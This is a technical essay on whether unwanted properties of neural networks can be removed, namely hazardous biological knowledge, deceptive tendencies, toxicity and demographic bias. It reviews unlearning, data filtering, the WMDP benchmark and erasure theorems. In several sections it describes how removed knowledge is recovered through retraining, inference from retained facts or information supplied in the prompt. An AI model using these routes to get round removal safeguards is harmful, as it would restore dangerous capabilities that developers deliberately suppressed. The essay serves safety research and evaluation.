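# Deciding when a safety-relevant property is not a separable component of a neural network

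## What it means for a property to be a separable component

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, an optimisation procedure feeds the network examples and repeatedly adjusts each value in whatever direction improves the answers. Nobody decides what each value will do, so a developer who later finds an unwelcome property in the network has no record of which values produce it. The developer has to ask whether the property is separable, meaning that some edit removes it while preserving the abilities worth keeping.

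Developers worry about three such properties in particular. Hazardous dual-use knowledge is information that serves both legitimate and harmful ends, such as laboratory techniques in virology. Deception is a tendency to mislead the people who rely on the system, rather than a set of facts. Demographic bias means that the network relies on a person's gender, race or other group membership where it should make no difference. The three may well differ in whether they are separable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) speculate that filtering training documents can keep scientific knowledge out of a network because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of the documents. They speculate that propensities such as toxicity may survive the same filter because they don't require precise knowledge.

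### Parameters, activations and features

The adjustable values are the network's *parameters*, or weights, which stay fixed after training unless someone edits them. *Activations* are the intermediate results the network computes between input and output, so they differ from input to input. The computation runs through layers, and each activation in a layer belongs to one *neuron*. If a layer has 4,000 neurons, one input produces 4,000 numbers there, which can be treated as a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. A *direction* in that space combines neurons in fixed proportions, and a network can represent a concept along a direction even when no single neuron represents it.

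Researchers use the word *feature* loosely for what a neuron or direction stands for, such as "this text is in French". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four senses of the word: single neurons, directions, entries in a dictionary that a second network learns from the activations, and parts of a circuit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts the nature of features among the field's most significant open questions. According to *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), a network's mechanisms do not in general correspond to its neurons, its layers or its attention heads (the units in a language model that carry information between words). Someone who wants to remove a mechanism therefore may not be able to do so by removing one of these parts.

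One reason for the mismatch is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a team at the AI developer Anthropic demonstrated this in very small networks, but thought it very unclear how much carried over to real ones. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a simple example with three colours in two dimensions. If the directions for red, green and blue are spaced evenly round a circle, they are 120 degrees apart, and a signal of strength 1 along green has a component of −0.5 along red. Deleting the activations' component along red therefore reduces the reading along green from 1 to 0.75. The reading of a blue signal along blue falls by the same amount. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, any two directions can overlap far less, but there are also many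 more features to overlap with.

Networks can store features in overlapping directions because most features are absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the cross-talk between overlapping features interference, and explains that it is rare when features are rarely active, so a later nonlinear step can suppress it. The paper also cautions that *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are not proof of superposition, though researchers often treat them as a sign of it. Perpendicular directions that are rotated away from the neuron axes also produce polysemantic neurons, without any overlap. The distinction matters for removing a feature, because finding the right rotation allows a clean removal only when the features are perpendicular.

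Two operations come up often. *Ablation* sets a component (a neuron, a direction, an attention head) to zero or to some neutral value to see what changes. *Unlearning* edits a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some knowledge or behaviour. No longer having knowledge is very different from no longer showing it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, review methods called unlearning and find that some lower the probability of certain answers, while others scramble internal representations, overwrite facts, or teach the model to refuse. They argue that none of these methods removes what the model learned from the training data.

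### A working definition

Anyone who claims that a property is gone from a network needs a criterion for its absence, and wrong answers are a poor one. A network that knows a topic perfectly but refuses to discuss it gets no questions right, while one that never encountered the topic still gets some right by guessing or by generalising from related material. Yoon and colleagues require a comparison with a second network, retrained without the unwanted data, and an explicit tolerance for how far the two may differ.

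Which data to leave out when training the second network depends on the goal. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that usually share a name. Untraining aims to match a network retrained without particular examples. If those examples are two pictures of circles, the retrained network still recognises circles because plenty of others remain in the training set. Unlearning aims to match a network retrained without any circles, which never learns the shape. Safety work nearly always aims for unlearning, because the developer holds only some examples of hazardous text but wants to remove the whole subject, including the parts nobody thought to collect.

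Call the data standing for the target the *forget set*, and the data standing for what must stay the *retain set*. A property is then separable if some edit brings the network close to a reference network that never had the property, keeps it close under a stated amount of retraining, and raises the loss (the average prediction error) on the retain set by no more than a stated amount. In symbols, with N for the original network, E for the edited one and R for the reference:

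d(Eₖ, Rₖ) ≤ ε for every k up to K, and L(E) − L(N) ≤ τ

Here k is the number of steps of further training on the target material, d measures the distance between the two networks' behaviour on the forget set, and L is the loss on the retain set. Both E and R receive the further training, because R will also learn the subject when trained on it. The edit must also take far less compute than training a new network. Otherwise, replacing every parameter in N with the corresponding parameter from R would count as an edit, and any property for which a reference exists would count as separable.

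Whether a property counts as separable can depend heavily on the tolerances, as an example with invented numbers shows. A network scores 60% on a four-option virology quiz, where guessing earns 25%. The reference scores 27%. The best possible edit lowers the network's score to 30%. After 500 steps of retraining on virology, the edited network scores 41% and the reference 33%, so the gap has grown from 3 points to 8. Meanwhile, the retain loss has risen from 2.00 to 2.06.

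| Largest gap allowed (ε) | Largest rise in retain loss allowed (τ) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.10 | separable |
| 5 points | 0.10 | not separable: the gap reached 8 points |
| 10 points | 0.05 | not separable: the loss rose by 0.06 |

The network is the same in all three rows. The retraining budget K also matters, because an evaluator who stopped before the gap passed 5 points would have reached the opposite verdict in the second row.

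The economist Herbert Simon (1962) made this observation about complex systems in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation divides it into rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room settles to a single temperature within a few hours, nearly independently of the others, and the whole building evens out after some days. Simon writes the rates of heat flow between cubicles as a matrix, with large entries for pairs in the same room and small ones elsewhere. He calls the system *nearly decomposable* if all the entries outside the room blocks are below some small number epsilon. He says the number of systems that qualify depends on "how good an approximation we insist upon". In his chemical example, a system decomposes into its molecules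 when epsilon is just under the strength of a covalent bond. If epsilon is low enough, the weaker bonds between molecules also count, so the pieces merge.

*On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) later made this idea explicit, describing decomposability as a continuum from aggregate systems to fully integrated ones. The rooms in Simon's example look independent over hours but turn out to be connected over days. Similarly, an edit to a neural network can look complete until someone retrains the model for long enough. Simon expected near-decomposability in nature because complex things evolve much faster when they can build on stable sub-assemblies. This argument probably doesn't carry over to neural networks, because training adjusts all of a network's parameters together.

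The definition also depends heavily on the reference network, which does not always exist even in principle. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict their definition to behaviours that trace back to an identifiable subset of the training data. They give edge detection as a capability that falls outside it, because it can arise from many different examples. Knowledge of virology can be traced to particular documents, but deception may be closer to edge detection, since ordinary fiction, negotiation and history all contain people misleading one another.

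### Outputs, activations, parameters and training data

A property can be separable in a network's outputs and still remain in its parameters. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a language model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on the English text alone. To remove Korean from the bilingual model, they trained it to copy the oracle's outputs until the two agreed almost exactly. They then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, and the bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the oracle learned it. As a control, they trained a randomly initialized network to copy the same oracle, and it learned Korean at about the oracle's pace. The two copies behaved almost identically before the Korean training, so the difference must lie in the parameters that the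 bilingual model kept from its original training.

Whether a concept counts as present in a network's activations depends on the method used to read them. *Concept erasure* transforms a network's representations so that a concept such as gender can no longer be read from them, but Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the guarantee may hold only against a chosen class of readout methods, such as linear classifiers. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features share a single dimension, and each is rarely active. The best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a readout with one simple nonlinearity recovers nearly all of both. For example, if one feature pushes the value up and the other pushes it down, discarding negative values isolates the first. Later layers of a network contain this sort of nonlinearity, so they can use information that a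 linear test misses.

Developers can intervene on the training data before the network exists. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dual-use biology out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The resulting models had little of the target knowledge and no observed loss of unrelated abilities, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material. Yet the models could use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them, so knowledge absent from the data and parameters could still appear in the outputs.

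Dispositions can also get through a data filter in another way. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which a model told to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes acquires the obsession. A filter that looks for mentions of cats would catch nothing. It is still disputed how general the effect is, and the paper's title ties it to LoRA, a low-compute fine-tuning method that trains small add-on matrices.

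### What a failed removal can show

A property meets the definition if at least one edit works, so a single successful edit is enough to show that the property is separable. A failed edit shows very little, because another edit might work. The weakest negative finding is *method failure*, which means that a particular removal method did not work on a particular network.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, show that testing only neurons can make two separable tasks look inseparable. They trained small recurrent networks, which process an input step by step, on eleven cognitive tasks, and picked two with no computation in common: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They then looked for a double dissociation, where ablating one part of the network harms only the first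 task and ablating another part harms only the second. In networks with the smooth "tanh" response function, ablating selected neurons scored 0.00 on their index, and searching for a better assignment of neurons raised the score to 0.08. Rotating the activation space before choosing what to ablate gave 0.37, and allowing non-perpendicular directions gave 0.47. The 0.47 is a partial result, since the same procedure reached 0.70 in networks with a different response function.

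Even a proof that unlearning is impossible may show only that one class of methods fails. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers two simple linear models trained on the same datasets in opposite orders. Both then unlearn by gradient ascent, which adjusts the parameters to increase the error on the forget set. The distance between the two models' predictions eventually grows exponentially with the number of steps. Both are supposed to end up near the same reference, so after enough steps at least one of them must miss it. The same divergence appeared in language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, where the damage to school-level mathematics varied by more than 20% depending on the order of training. But the theorem covers only methods that rely solely on gradients computed on the forget set, so it doesn't rule out success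 by a method that also uses the retain set.

A stronger finding is that a property is *inseparable in this network*, meaning that no edit of these trained weights removes it without an unacceptable loss of other abilities, although a differently trained network might lack it. Nobody can try every edit, so the evidence has to be that several unlike methods fail at the same tolerances, preferably with an explanation, such as a measured overlap between the property and the abilities that must stay. Evidence from other training runs distinguishes this claim from the claim that the task itself requires the property. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of one-billion-parameter language models on a fixed quantity of clean text, adding posts from the abusive forum 4chan until these made up as much as a quarter of the data. The models trained on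 more 4chan posts initially wrote more toxic text. They also represented toxicity more distinctly, and steering their activations away from it reduced toxicity further for a given loss of general ability. So when toxicity is hard to remove from a model that has seen only clean text, the cause may well be the training data rather than anything required by the task of writing English.

The strongest possible finding is that a property is *inseparable from the task*, meaning that any network with the retained abilities would have the property too. This claim covers networks that nobody has built yet, so no number of failed edits can establish it. A single counterexample refutes it. For example, Lee and colleagues trained an English-only oracle, which refutes the idea that a model of its kind cannot handle English without also learning Korean.

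To establish the claim takes something like a theorem, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give an idea of what one looks like. They consider any agent that can pursue goals made of up to n successive sub-goals in a finite, stable, fully visible environment, and that falls short of the best possible success rate by at most a fraction δ. From such an agent's choices alone, they prove, one can compute every transition probability P of the environment (the chance that a given action in a given state leads to some other state) with an error of at most

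√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with even odds, the choices of an agent that handles goals 51 steps deep, and succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, determine the probability to within about 0.14. The proof assumes nothing about architecture or training, so no training method can produce an agent with that competence but no world model. The result does depend on the competence, since Richens and colleagues prove that when agents pursue only immediate, one-step goals, even perfect choices give no useful bound on the transition probabilities. Anyone who calls a property inseparable from a task therefore has to say exactly which abilities the task includes, because a slightly less demanding set of abilities may not require the property.

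## Stating what must go and what must stay

Whether knowledge counts as separable depends on what the developer wants to remove and keep, as well as on the network. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) edited Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. Accuracy on their biological hazard questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. A developer who can accept that loss would call the knowledge separable. But accuracy on virology, one of the 57 subjects, fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, so a developer building a tool for medical students would call the same edit a failure.

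The overall score barely shows the damage because virology is a small part of it. If every subject counted equally, losing 30 points in one would lower the average by about half a point.

### Forget, retain and adjacent sets

The specification therefore needs a third set of data beside the forget set and the retain set. The *adjacent set* stands for what must stay but lies close to the target. Suppose a developer wants to remove knowledge of how to make pathogens more dangerous. The three sets might look like this:

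| Set | Contents | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | research on making viruses more transmissible or more virulent | scores fall to those of a network that never learned the subject |
| Adjacent | introductory virology, immunology, vaccine development, treatment of infectious disease | each subject loses no more than a stated amount |
| Retain | general biology, the rest of medicine, chemistry, unrelated subjects such as law | the average loses no more than a stated amount |

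Experts can disagree about which knowledge must go and which must stay. Viral vectors are viruses altered to carry genes into cells, and gene therapy relies on them. Li and colleagues class knowledge of them as hazardous because they believe the public gains little from wide access to it. In an early version of the benchmark, 345 of the 1,520 biology questions concerned viral vectors. A gene-therapy company would put those questions in its adjacent set, so an edit that did well on the benchmark would fail the company's specification.

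Deciding what to remove and what to keep may also be harder in some fields than in others. Li and colleagues wrote questions to test for hazardous chemistry knowledge but did not try to remove that knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general abilities. They think that knowledge of historical bioweapons programmes could be removed without much harm to defensive work, but that most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders.

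An edit also needs examples of what to preserve, which can differ from the examples used to judge it. Li and colleagues collected general biology papers to serve as these examples, but found that their method worked better with Wikipedia text, because material close to the target tended to restore the removed knowledge. Wikipedia text gave the method little information about where ordinary virology ended and hazardous virology began, and the method removed both. So far, then, the loss of virology is a failure of the method, and another method might make better use of the biology papers.

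The same team tried removing school and university subjects, again from Zephyr-7B, and checked a neighbouring subject each time:

| Subject removed | Accuracy on it | Neighbouring subject | Accuracy on the neighbour | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 | 58.6 → 50.8 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 | 58.6 → 56.1 |
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 | 58.6 → 56.6 |

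A neighbouring subject is a useful test only if the original network is good at it. The model scored only 34.6% on mathematics before the removal of physics, less than ten points above chance, so the score had little room to fall and is weak evidence that the removal spared mathematics.

Evaluators sometimes leave out the adjacent set for good reasons. When O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models kept their general abilities, they excluded virology and medical genomics because both overlap with the hazard questions. The nearest subjects they tested were high-school and college biology. They observed no loss in unrelated abilities, but that result does not rule out a large loss in introductory virology, where Li and colleagues found one.

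### A benchmark as a stand-in for the target

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning. To write the questions, Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. An edit should keep the lowest level, such as general biology, and remove the highest, which is knowledge of how to produce a weapon. Because publishing questions about the highest level would be irresponsible, they ask about the middle level, such as expert virology, and choose questions on precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous knowledge. They reason that an edit that removes the middle level should also remove much of the highest.

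To check this, they used 122 biology questions that they had set aside while writing the benchmark because they were too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after the edit. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track scores on more hazardous ones. However, the private questions came from the same writing process and had the same format, so testing on them can't reveal a weakness in the format.

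The format has weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A network with no knowledge of the subject could therefore score well above the 25% expected from guessing, and an evaluator would wrongly conclude that knowledge remained. To address this, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For 1,076 questions, they also measured the probability the network assigned to each answer without showing it the options. Even so, when they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, the models' scores often rose. They suspect that the documents helped the models exploit patterns in the tests.

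A high WMDP score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, since the model may know the separate facts without being able to combine them into a plan. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a fixed set of questions can't cover new threats as they emerge. A developer who uses WMDP should state the target as "knowledge of the kind these questions test" and argue separately that removing that knowledge reduces the risk.

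### Facts, dispositions and dependence on a group

So far, the target has been knowledge, which a developer can specify with documents and test with questions. A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and it has to be specified differently. A network can encode every insult in English and rarely produce one, so the forget set for toxicity should consist of situations that tend to provoke abuse, and the measurement should be how often the network produces it. The adjacent set might include recognising abuse in other people's messages, or quoting it in a summary of a court case. The corresponding sets for deception are harder to specify, and it may not be possible to write them.

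Demographic bias may not be visible in any single output. A network that ranks job applicants may give each of them a plausible score and still score women lower than equally qualified men. The property to remove is a statistical dependence of the outputs on group membership. The specification has to name the groups, say which other characteristics to hold equal, and set the largest acceptable gap.

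Whether a removal works may depend on whether its target is knowledge or a disposition. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesised that filters stop knowledge better than dispositions, to reconcile apparently conflicting results. Their own filtering had kept out biological knowledge, and Lee and colleagues' distillation experiments were consistent with that result. But two other teams filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, then trained the models to behave safely, and found that these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. Those teams suggested that a network must understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

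O'Brien and colleagues ran further tests on one of the other teams' filtered models. Versions of it did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models, and they produced the unwanted behaviour when a prompt contained a few examples of it. This fits the hypothesis, because a network can pick up a manner of speaking from a few examples but can't work out a laboratory protocol from them. However, the projects being compared used different models, filters and attacks. Filtering both kinds of text equally thoroughly from the same training data would test the hypothesis much better.

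Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, compared the two kinds of target by editing four open models of seven to eight billion parameters. To remove dangerous knowledge, they fine-tuned each model so that hazardous text produced activations pointing in an arbitrary direction. The same objective, applied to toxic text, reduced toxicity by only 2–3%.

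They then designed an objective for toxicity. They trained simple classifiers at several depths of the network to detect toxic text from the activations, then fine-tuned the model until toxic text produced little activation along each classifier's direction. This reduced toxicity by 6–24%. In the one model where they compared the classifiers' directions, most pairs from different depths were more than 60 degrees apart, so a single direction would have missed much of what the classifiers found.

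These results support the hypothesis less strongly than they may seem to. The toxicity objective acted on nine layers, and in a test on one of the models, changing only one or two layers barely reduced toxicity. Some of the improvement may therefore come from editing more of the network. The knowledge objective was also unreliable at removing knowledge. Atil and colleagues score each edit by multiplying how much it removes by how much general ability remains, adjusting both for guessing where the test is multiple-choice. Their knowledge method scored best on three models but 0.00 on the fourth, Llama 3.1, where the unedited model scored 0.29. The results show that a method designed for one kind of target can fail on another, but they are not evidence that toxicity is inseparable.

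### When retained facts imply the target

Even with the right kind of forget set, a removal can succeed on every listed fact and achieve nothing. Suppose a network knows five facts about a family without stepchildren:

- **T.** Nora's child is Paul.
- **A.** Nora's husband is Hugo.
- **B.** Paul's father is Hugo.
- **C.** Paul's sister is Lena.
- **D.** Lena's mother is Nora.

The developer wants to remove T. If the edit deletes only T, anyone can recover it from A and B, or from C and D. To prevent this, the edit must also delete one fact from each pair. There are four ways to do this, and each deletes three facts and keeps two. The edit must also remove restatements of the deleted facts, because deleting A is useless if the network still stores the fact that Hugo's wife is Nora.

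Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call a fact *deeply unlearned* if nobody can derive it from the retained facts by a stated set of rules. A *minimal deep unlearning set* is a set of deletions that achieves this and contains nothing superfluous, like the four in the example. If U is the set of facts that an edit deletes and M is a minimal set, they measure

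recall = |U ∩ M| / |M|

for whichever M gives the highest value. Accuracy is then the share of facts outside that M which the network still knows. An edit that deletes T, A and B has deleted three facts, yet it has left C and D in place. Its recall is only 2/3.

They invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and taught these to four language models of up to eight billion parameters. They wrote 48 rules of inference and used four unlearning methods to remove 55 facts, one at a time. Gradient ascent, which trains the network to get the target wrong, could remove only the target fact without much other loss. But no method reached an average of 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any of the models. The best accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, so removing a single fact properly meant losing nearly a quarter of the others. The losses were again greatest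 close to the target. In the two larger models, gradient ascent preserved more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

Real facts rarely follow from one another so strictly. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had apparently unlearned a target fact, that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model retained the facts that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. These facts don't prove the target, but they make it a good guess. Wei and colleagues tested 200 facts per model and used another language model to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly the retained facts supported each target. In most cases, counting such inferences lowered the measured success of unlearning by at least 20%. They also found that when an edit preserved over 80%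 of the model's answers about nearby facts, it largely preserved the supporting facts too. A strict requirement to preserve the adjacent set can therefore leave the target inferable.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, measured this trade-off in two recent models, using 100 facts about the characters in Harry Potter. They looked for the chains of facts that support each target, and then tried three forget sets. One held only the targets, and another added every supporting fact they had found. The third added only a *minimum cut*, the cheapest selection of facts that breaks every chain, where a fact costs more to delete if the model is more confident of it. With an unlearning method that also trains on facts to keep, the results were:

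| Facts deleted | Qwen3.5-27B: chains broken | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma4-31B: chains broken | Gemma4-31B: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

The score for broken chains runs from 0 to 1 and counts a chain as partly broken when the model becomes less confident of it. For Qwen the minimum cut is clearly a good compromise, but for Gemma it leaves much of the support intact. The figures for nearby answers also understate how much other knowledge the model loses, because Wang and colleagues exclude the supporting facts. In biology, those facts might well be textbook material that the developer wants to keep.

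Listing the supporting facts in advance is also hard. Wang and colleagues found 828 valid chains by asking Gemma about related people and places, and 1,376 when they added names decoded from the model's intermediate activations. Results were worse with longer lists of targets, with the average score for broken chains in Qwen falling from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

Inference gives one of the few easy ways to establish the strongest negative finding, that T is inseparable from the task. If T can be derived from facts A, B, C and D, no network can satisfy a specification that keeps all four and also requires that nobody can derive T from the network's knowledge. The derivation proves this even if the network cannot perform it, since a user can extract A and B and do the rest. The developer then has to change the specification, either by giving up some supporting facts or by accepting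 that T remains derivable.

### When the prompt supplies what is missing

A user can also put the missing information into the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, a user can write that a "tiger" is a big, striped cat, and the network can reason about tigers again. The developer could remove stripes as well, but then the network would lose the concept of a zebra. The same problem arises with a network that never saw a tiger in training, so no improvement in unlearning can solve it.

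Whether it matters that a user can type removed information back in depends on why it was removed. Shumailov and colleagues limit their argument to developers who want to stop a model from doing something. Someone who wants a company to delete their personal data has a different aim, and a user typing the data back in doesn't show that the company kept it.

O'Brien and colleagues measured this weakness in their filtered models with 1,000 questions that a language model had written from the abstracts of biology papers. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, stopped the models from using an abstract in the prompt, but no longer did so once the researchers combined the abstracts with fine-tuning. A model that can't use an abstract in its prompt has also lost some ability to read biology, which a developer may have wanted to keep. O'Brien and colleagues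 note that someone who can find the information with a search tool may gain little from the model. They suggest that the operator of a closed model could benefit from the weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

### Questions to settle before testing

A specification should answer these questions before anyone runs a test:

- Is the target a body of knowledge, a disposition, or a dependence of outputs on group membership?
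- Which documents, situations or comparisons stand for the target, and who decides borderline cases such as viral vectors?
- Which abilities lie closest to the target, and how much may each of them lose on its own?
- What would a network without the property score on the chosen test, including by tricks such as picking the longest answer?
- Does a fact count as removed if a user can infer it from what remains? If not, which supporting facts may the edit delete?
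- Must the network be unable to use the information even when a prompt supplies it?
- How much further training must the removal withstand?

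## Estimating the overlap before intervening

Before changing any weights, a developer who has written a specification can estimate how much the target overlaps with the abilities that must stay. Researchers call this overlap *entanglement*, and it can involve shared representations, processing or parameters. Editing anything shared may cause *collateral damage*, the loss of abilities that were supposed to stay. A reliable estimate would help the developer decide what to attempt and interpret failures. If a removal fails on a property that looked well separated, the problem is probably the method.

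### The information that goes with a concept

The most general way to estimate the overlap is to calculate how much other information must be lost when a concept is erased, without considering how the network works. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies an eraser that turns a representation X, such as a network's activations on a job application, into an altered version Z. Z should conceal a concept A, such as the applicant's gender, while preserving as much else about X as possible. The entropy H(X) is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify X, and H(X|A) is the number needed by someone who already knows A. The mutual information I(Z;X) is the number of bits Z provides about X.

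The eraser sees X but not A, so Z can depend on gender only through the application. It follows that

I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A)

Here I(Z;A) is the information Z carries about the concept, and I(Z;X|A) is the information Z adds about X once the concept is known. The second term can't exceed H(X|A). Perfect erasure means I(Z;A) is zero, so Z keeps at most H(X|A) bits. If the developer requires Z to keep u bits, Z carries at least max(0, u − H(X|A)) bits about the concept.

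Suppose there are eight equally likely applications, four from women and four from men. Identifying one takes 3 bits, or 2 bits for someone who knows the applicant's gender. A perfect eraser therefore keeps at most 2 of the 3 bits. It can keep 2 bits by pairing each woman's application with a man's and outputting only the number of the pair. If the developer wants to keep 2.5 bits, the output must reveal at least 0.5 bits about gender. An eraser can meet this minimum by outputting the pair number for two of the pairs and the exact application for the other two, which reveals the gender half the time.

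The theory assumes that there are finitely many possible representations, that they outnumber the groups, and that no representation occurs in two groups. The representation X then determines the concept A, so perfect erasure removes at least H(A) bits of information about X. H(A) is at most one bit for a concept with two values. A network's activations on a long document may carry far more than that, so by this measure, erasing a single two-valued concept seems to lose relatively little information.

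The true loss can be larger than the limit for two reasons. First, the limit isn't always reachable. An eraser can reach it if the groups' distributions match once their members are relabelled, as they do when all eight applications are equally likely, but not if one group has a very common application and three rare ones while the other has four equally common ones. Second, the limit gives every bit equal value. In the example, any pairing keeps 2 bits, including one that pairs a surgeon with a lorry driver. A hospital couldn't use that output to hire a surgeon, even though it contains as much information as the theory allows. A developer who cares about particular abilities needs an estimate that takes those abilities into account.

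### The cost of one small step

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, estimate the overlap from the network's gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest. They compute one gradient for the forget set and another for the retain set. If the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, a step that makes the network worse at the target also makes it worse at what it should keep.

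Let φ be the angle between the two gradients. The developer takes a step of limited length, and demands that it raise the forget loss by a fraction q of the most that any step of that length could achieve. In these terms, their theorem makes a rise in the retain loss unavoidable exactly when

cos φ > √(1 − q²)

A developer who wants 60% of the possible rise can avoid damage only if the angle is at least about 37 degrees, while 10% requires only about 6 degrees. A small rise is therefore almost always possible without damaging performance on the retain set, at least for one step.

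The result relies on a linear approximation that is accurate only for small steps, and unlearning in practice takes many steps. The gradients change along the way, and Chen and colleagues point out that the two aims can become harder to reconcile after several rounds. The retain gradient is also an average, so it can hide a conflict with a small adjacent set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured each retained example's distance from the forget set in representation space and found that the nearest examples changed most after unlearning. It therefore makes sense to compute a separate gradient for each adjacent subject.

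### Overlapping regions in an image generator

A recent theorem links the cost of a whole edit to overlap in the activations. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, consider text-to-image diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it step by step into a picture that fits a prompt. Suppose a developer wants the model to stop drawing horses but to go on drawing donkeys. At any chosen layer and step, the prompts that lead to pictures of horses produce activations that fill some region of the activation space. Prompts for donkeys fill another region, which may overlap with it. The theorem is

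γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

where

- κ (kappa) is the share of the target's region that also belongs to other concepts, with each region widened by a small radius;
- ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model draws the target;
- γ is the damage, defined as the average distance by which the edit moves the activations on prompts for other concepts;
- L is a smoothness constant: if the activations move by one unit, the probability of drawing a concept changes by at most L.

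With invented values of κ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and L = 0.1, the edit must move the activations for other concepts by at least 4.5 units on average.

The proof has three steps:

1. Before the edit, a prompt in the horse region produces a horse. Afterwards it does so with probability at most ε. The probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε, so by smoothness the activations have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
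2. A share κ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts. Prompts for those concepts that land in the shared part move at least as far, provided that the edit treats neighbouring activations alike.
3. If at least a share κ of all prompts for other concepts land in the shared part, the average movement over those prompts is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

The third step needs an assumption that looks false. κ is a share of the horse region, but the step requires the same share of the *prompts for other concepts* to land in that region, and the theorem spreads those prompts evenly over every concept except the target. Wang and colleagues' experiments use 65 labels, and seven of the other 64 count as neighbours of horse. Even if every prompt for those seven landed in the horse region, they would make up only 11% of the prompts, whereas the estimated κ for horse is 0.81. The bound is more believable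 if the average covers only the neighbours, which is how the experiments measure damage.

The second step is also open to doubt. An edit can act on a prompt's text before the chosen layer processes it, so the edit may treat "horse" and "donkey" differently even when their activations at that layer are nearly the same.

### Testing the theorem's assumptions

To test smoothness, the team changed prompts in four ways, from substituting a synonym to naming an unrelated object. They measured how far the activations moved and how much the probability of drawing the original concept changed. The probability never changed by more than 0.174 per unit of distance. This is reasonable evidence for smoothness in the unedited model. But the proof compares the unedited model with the edited one, and an edit may alter later layers so that the same activations lead to a different picture.

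The theorem also assumes that any successful edit moves every activation in the target's region by some minimum distance, which is about 5.5 units if L is 0.174 and ε is 0.05. Six methods for erasing horses moved the activations on horse prompts by averages of roughly 6 to 16 units, which is consistent with this. But the same paper includes a counterexample called SEOT, a method that adjusts the encoded prompt while the model generates the image. It suppressed castles on 98% of the prompts that named them without measurably moving the activations at another layer. The theorem therefore doesn't cover every edit at every layer, and a developer who measures κ at one layer has to check that the edit acts there.

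### Moved activations and damaged pictures

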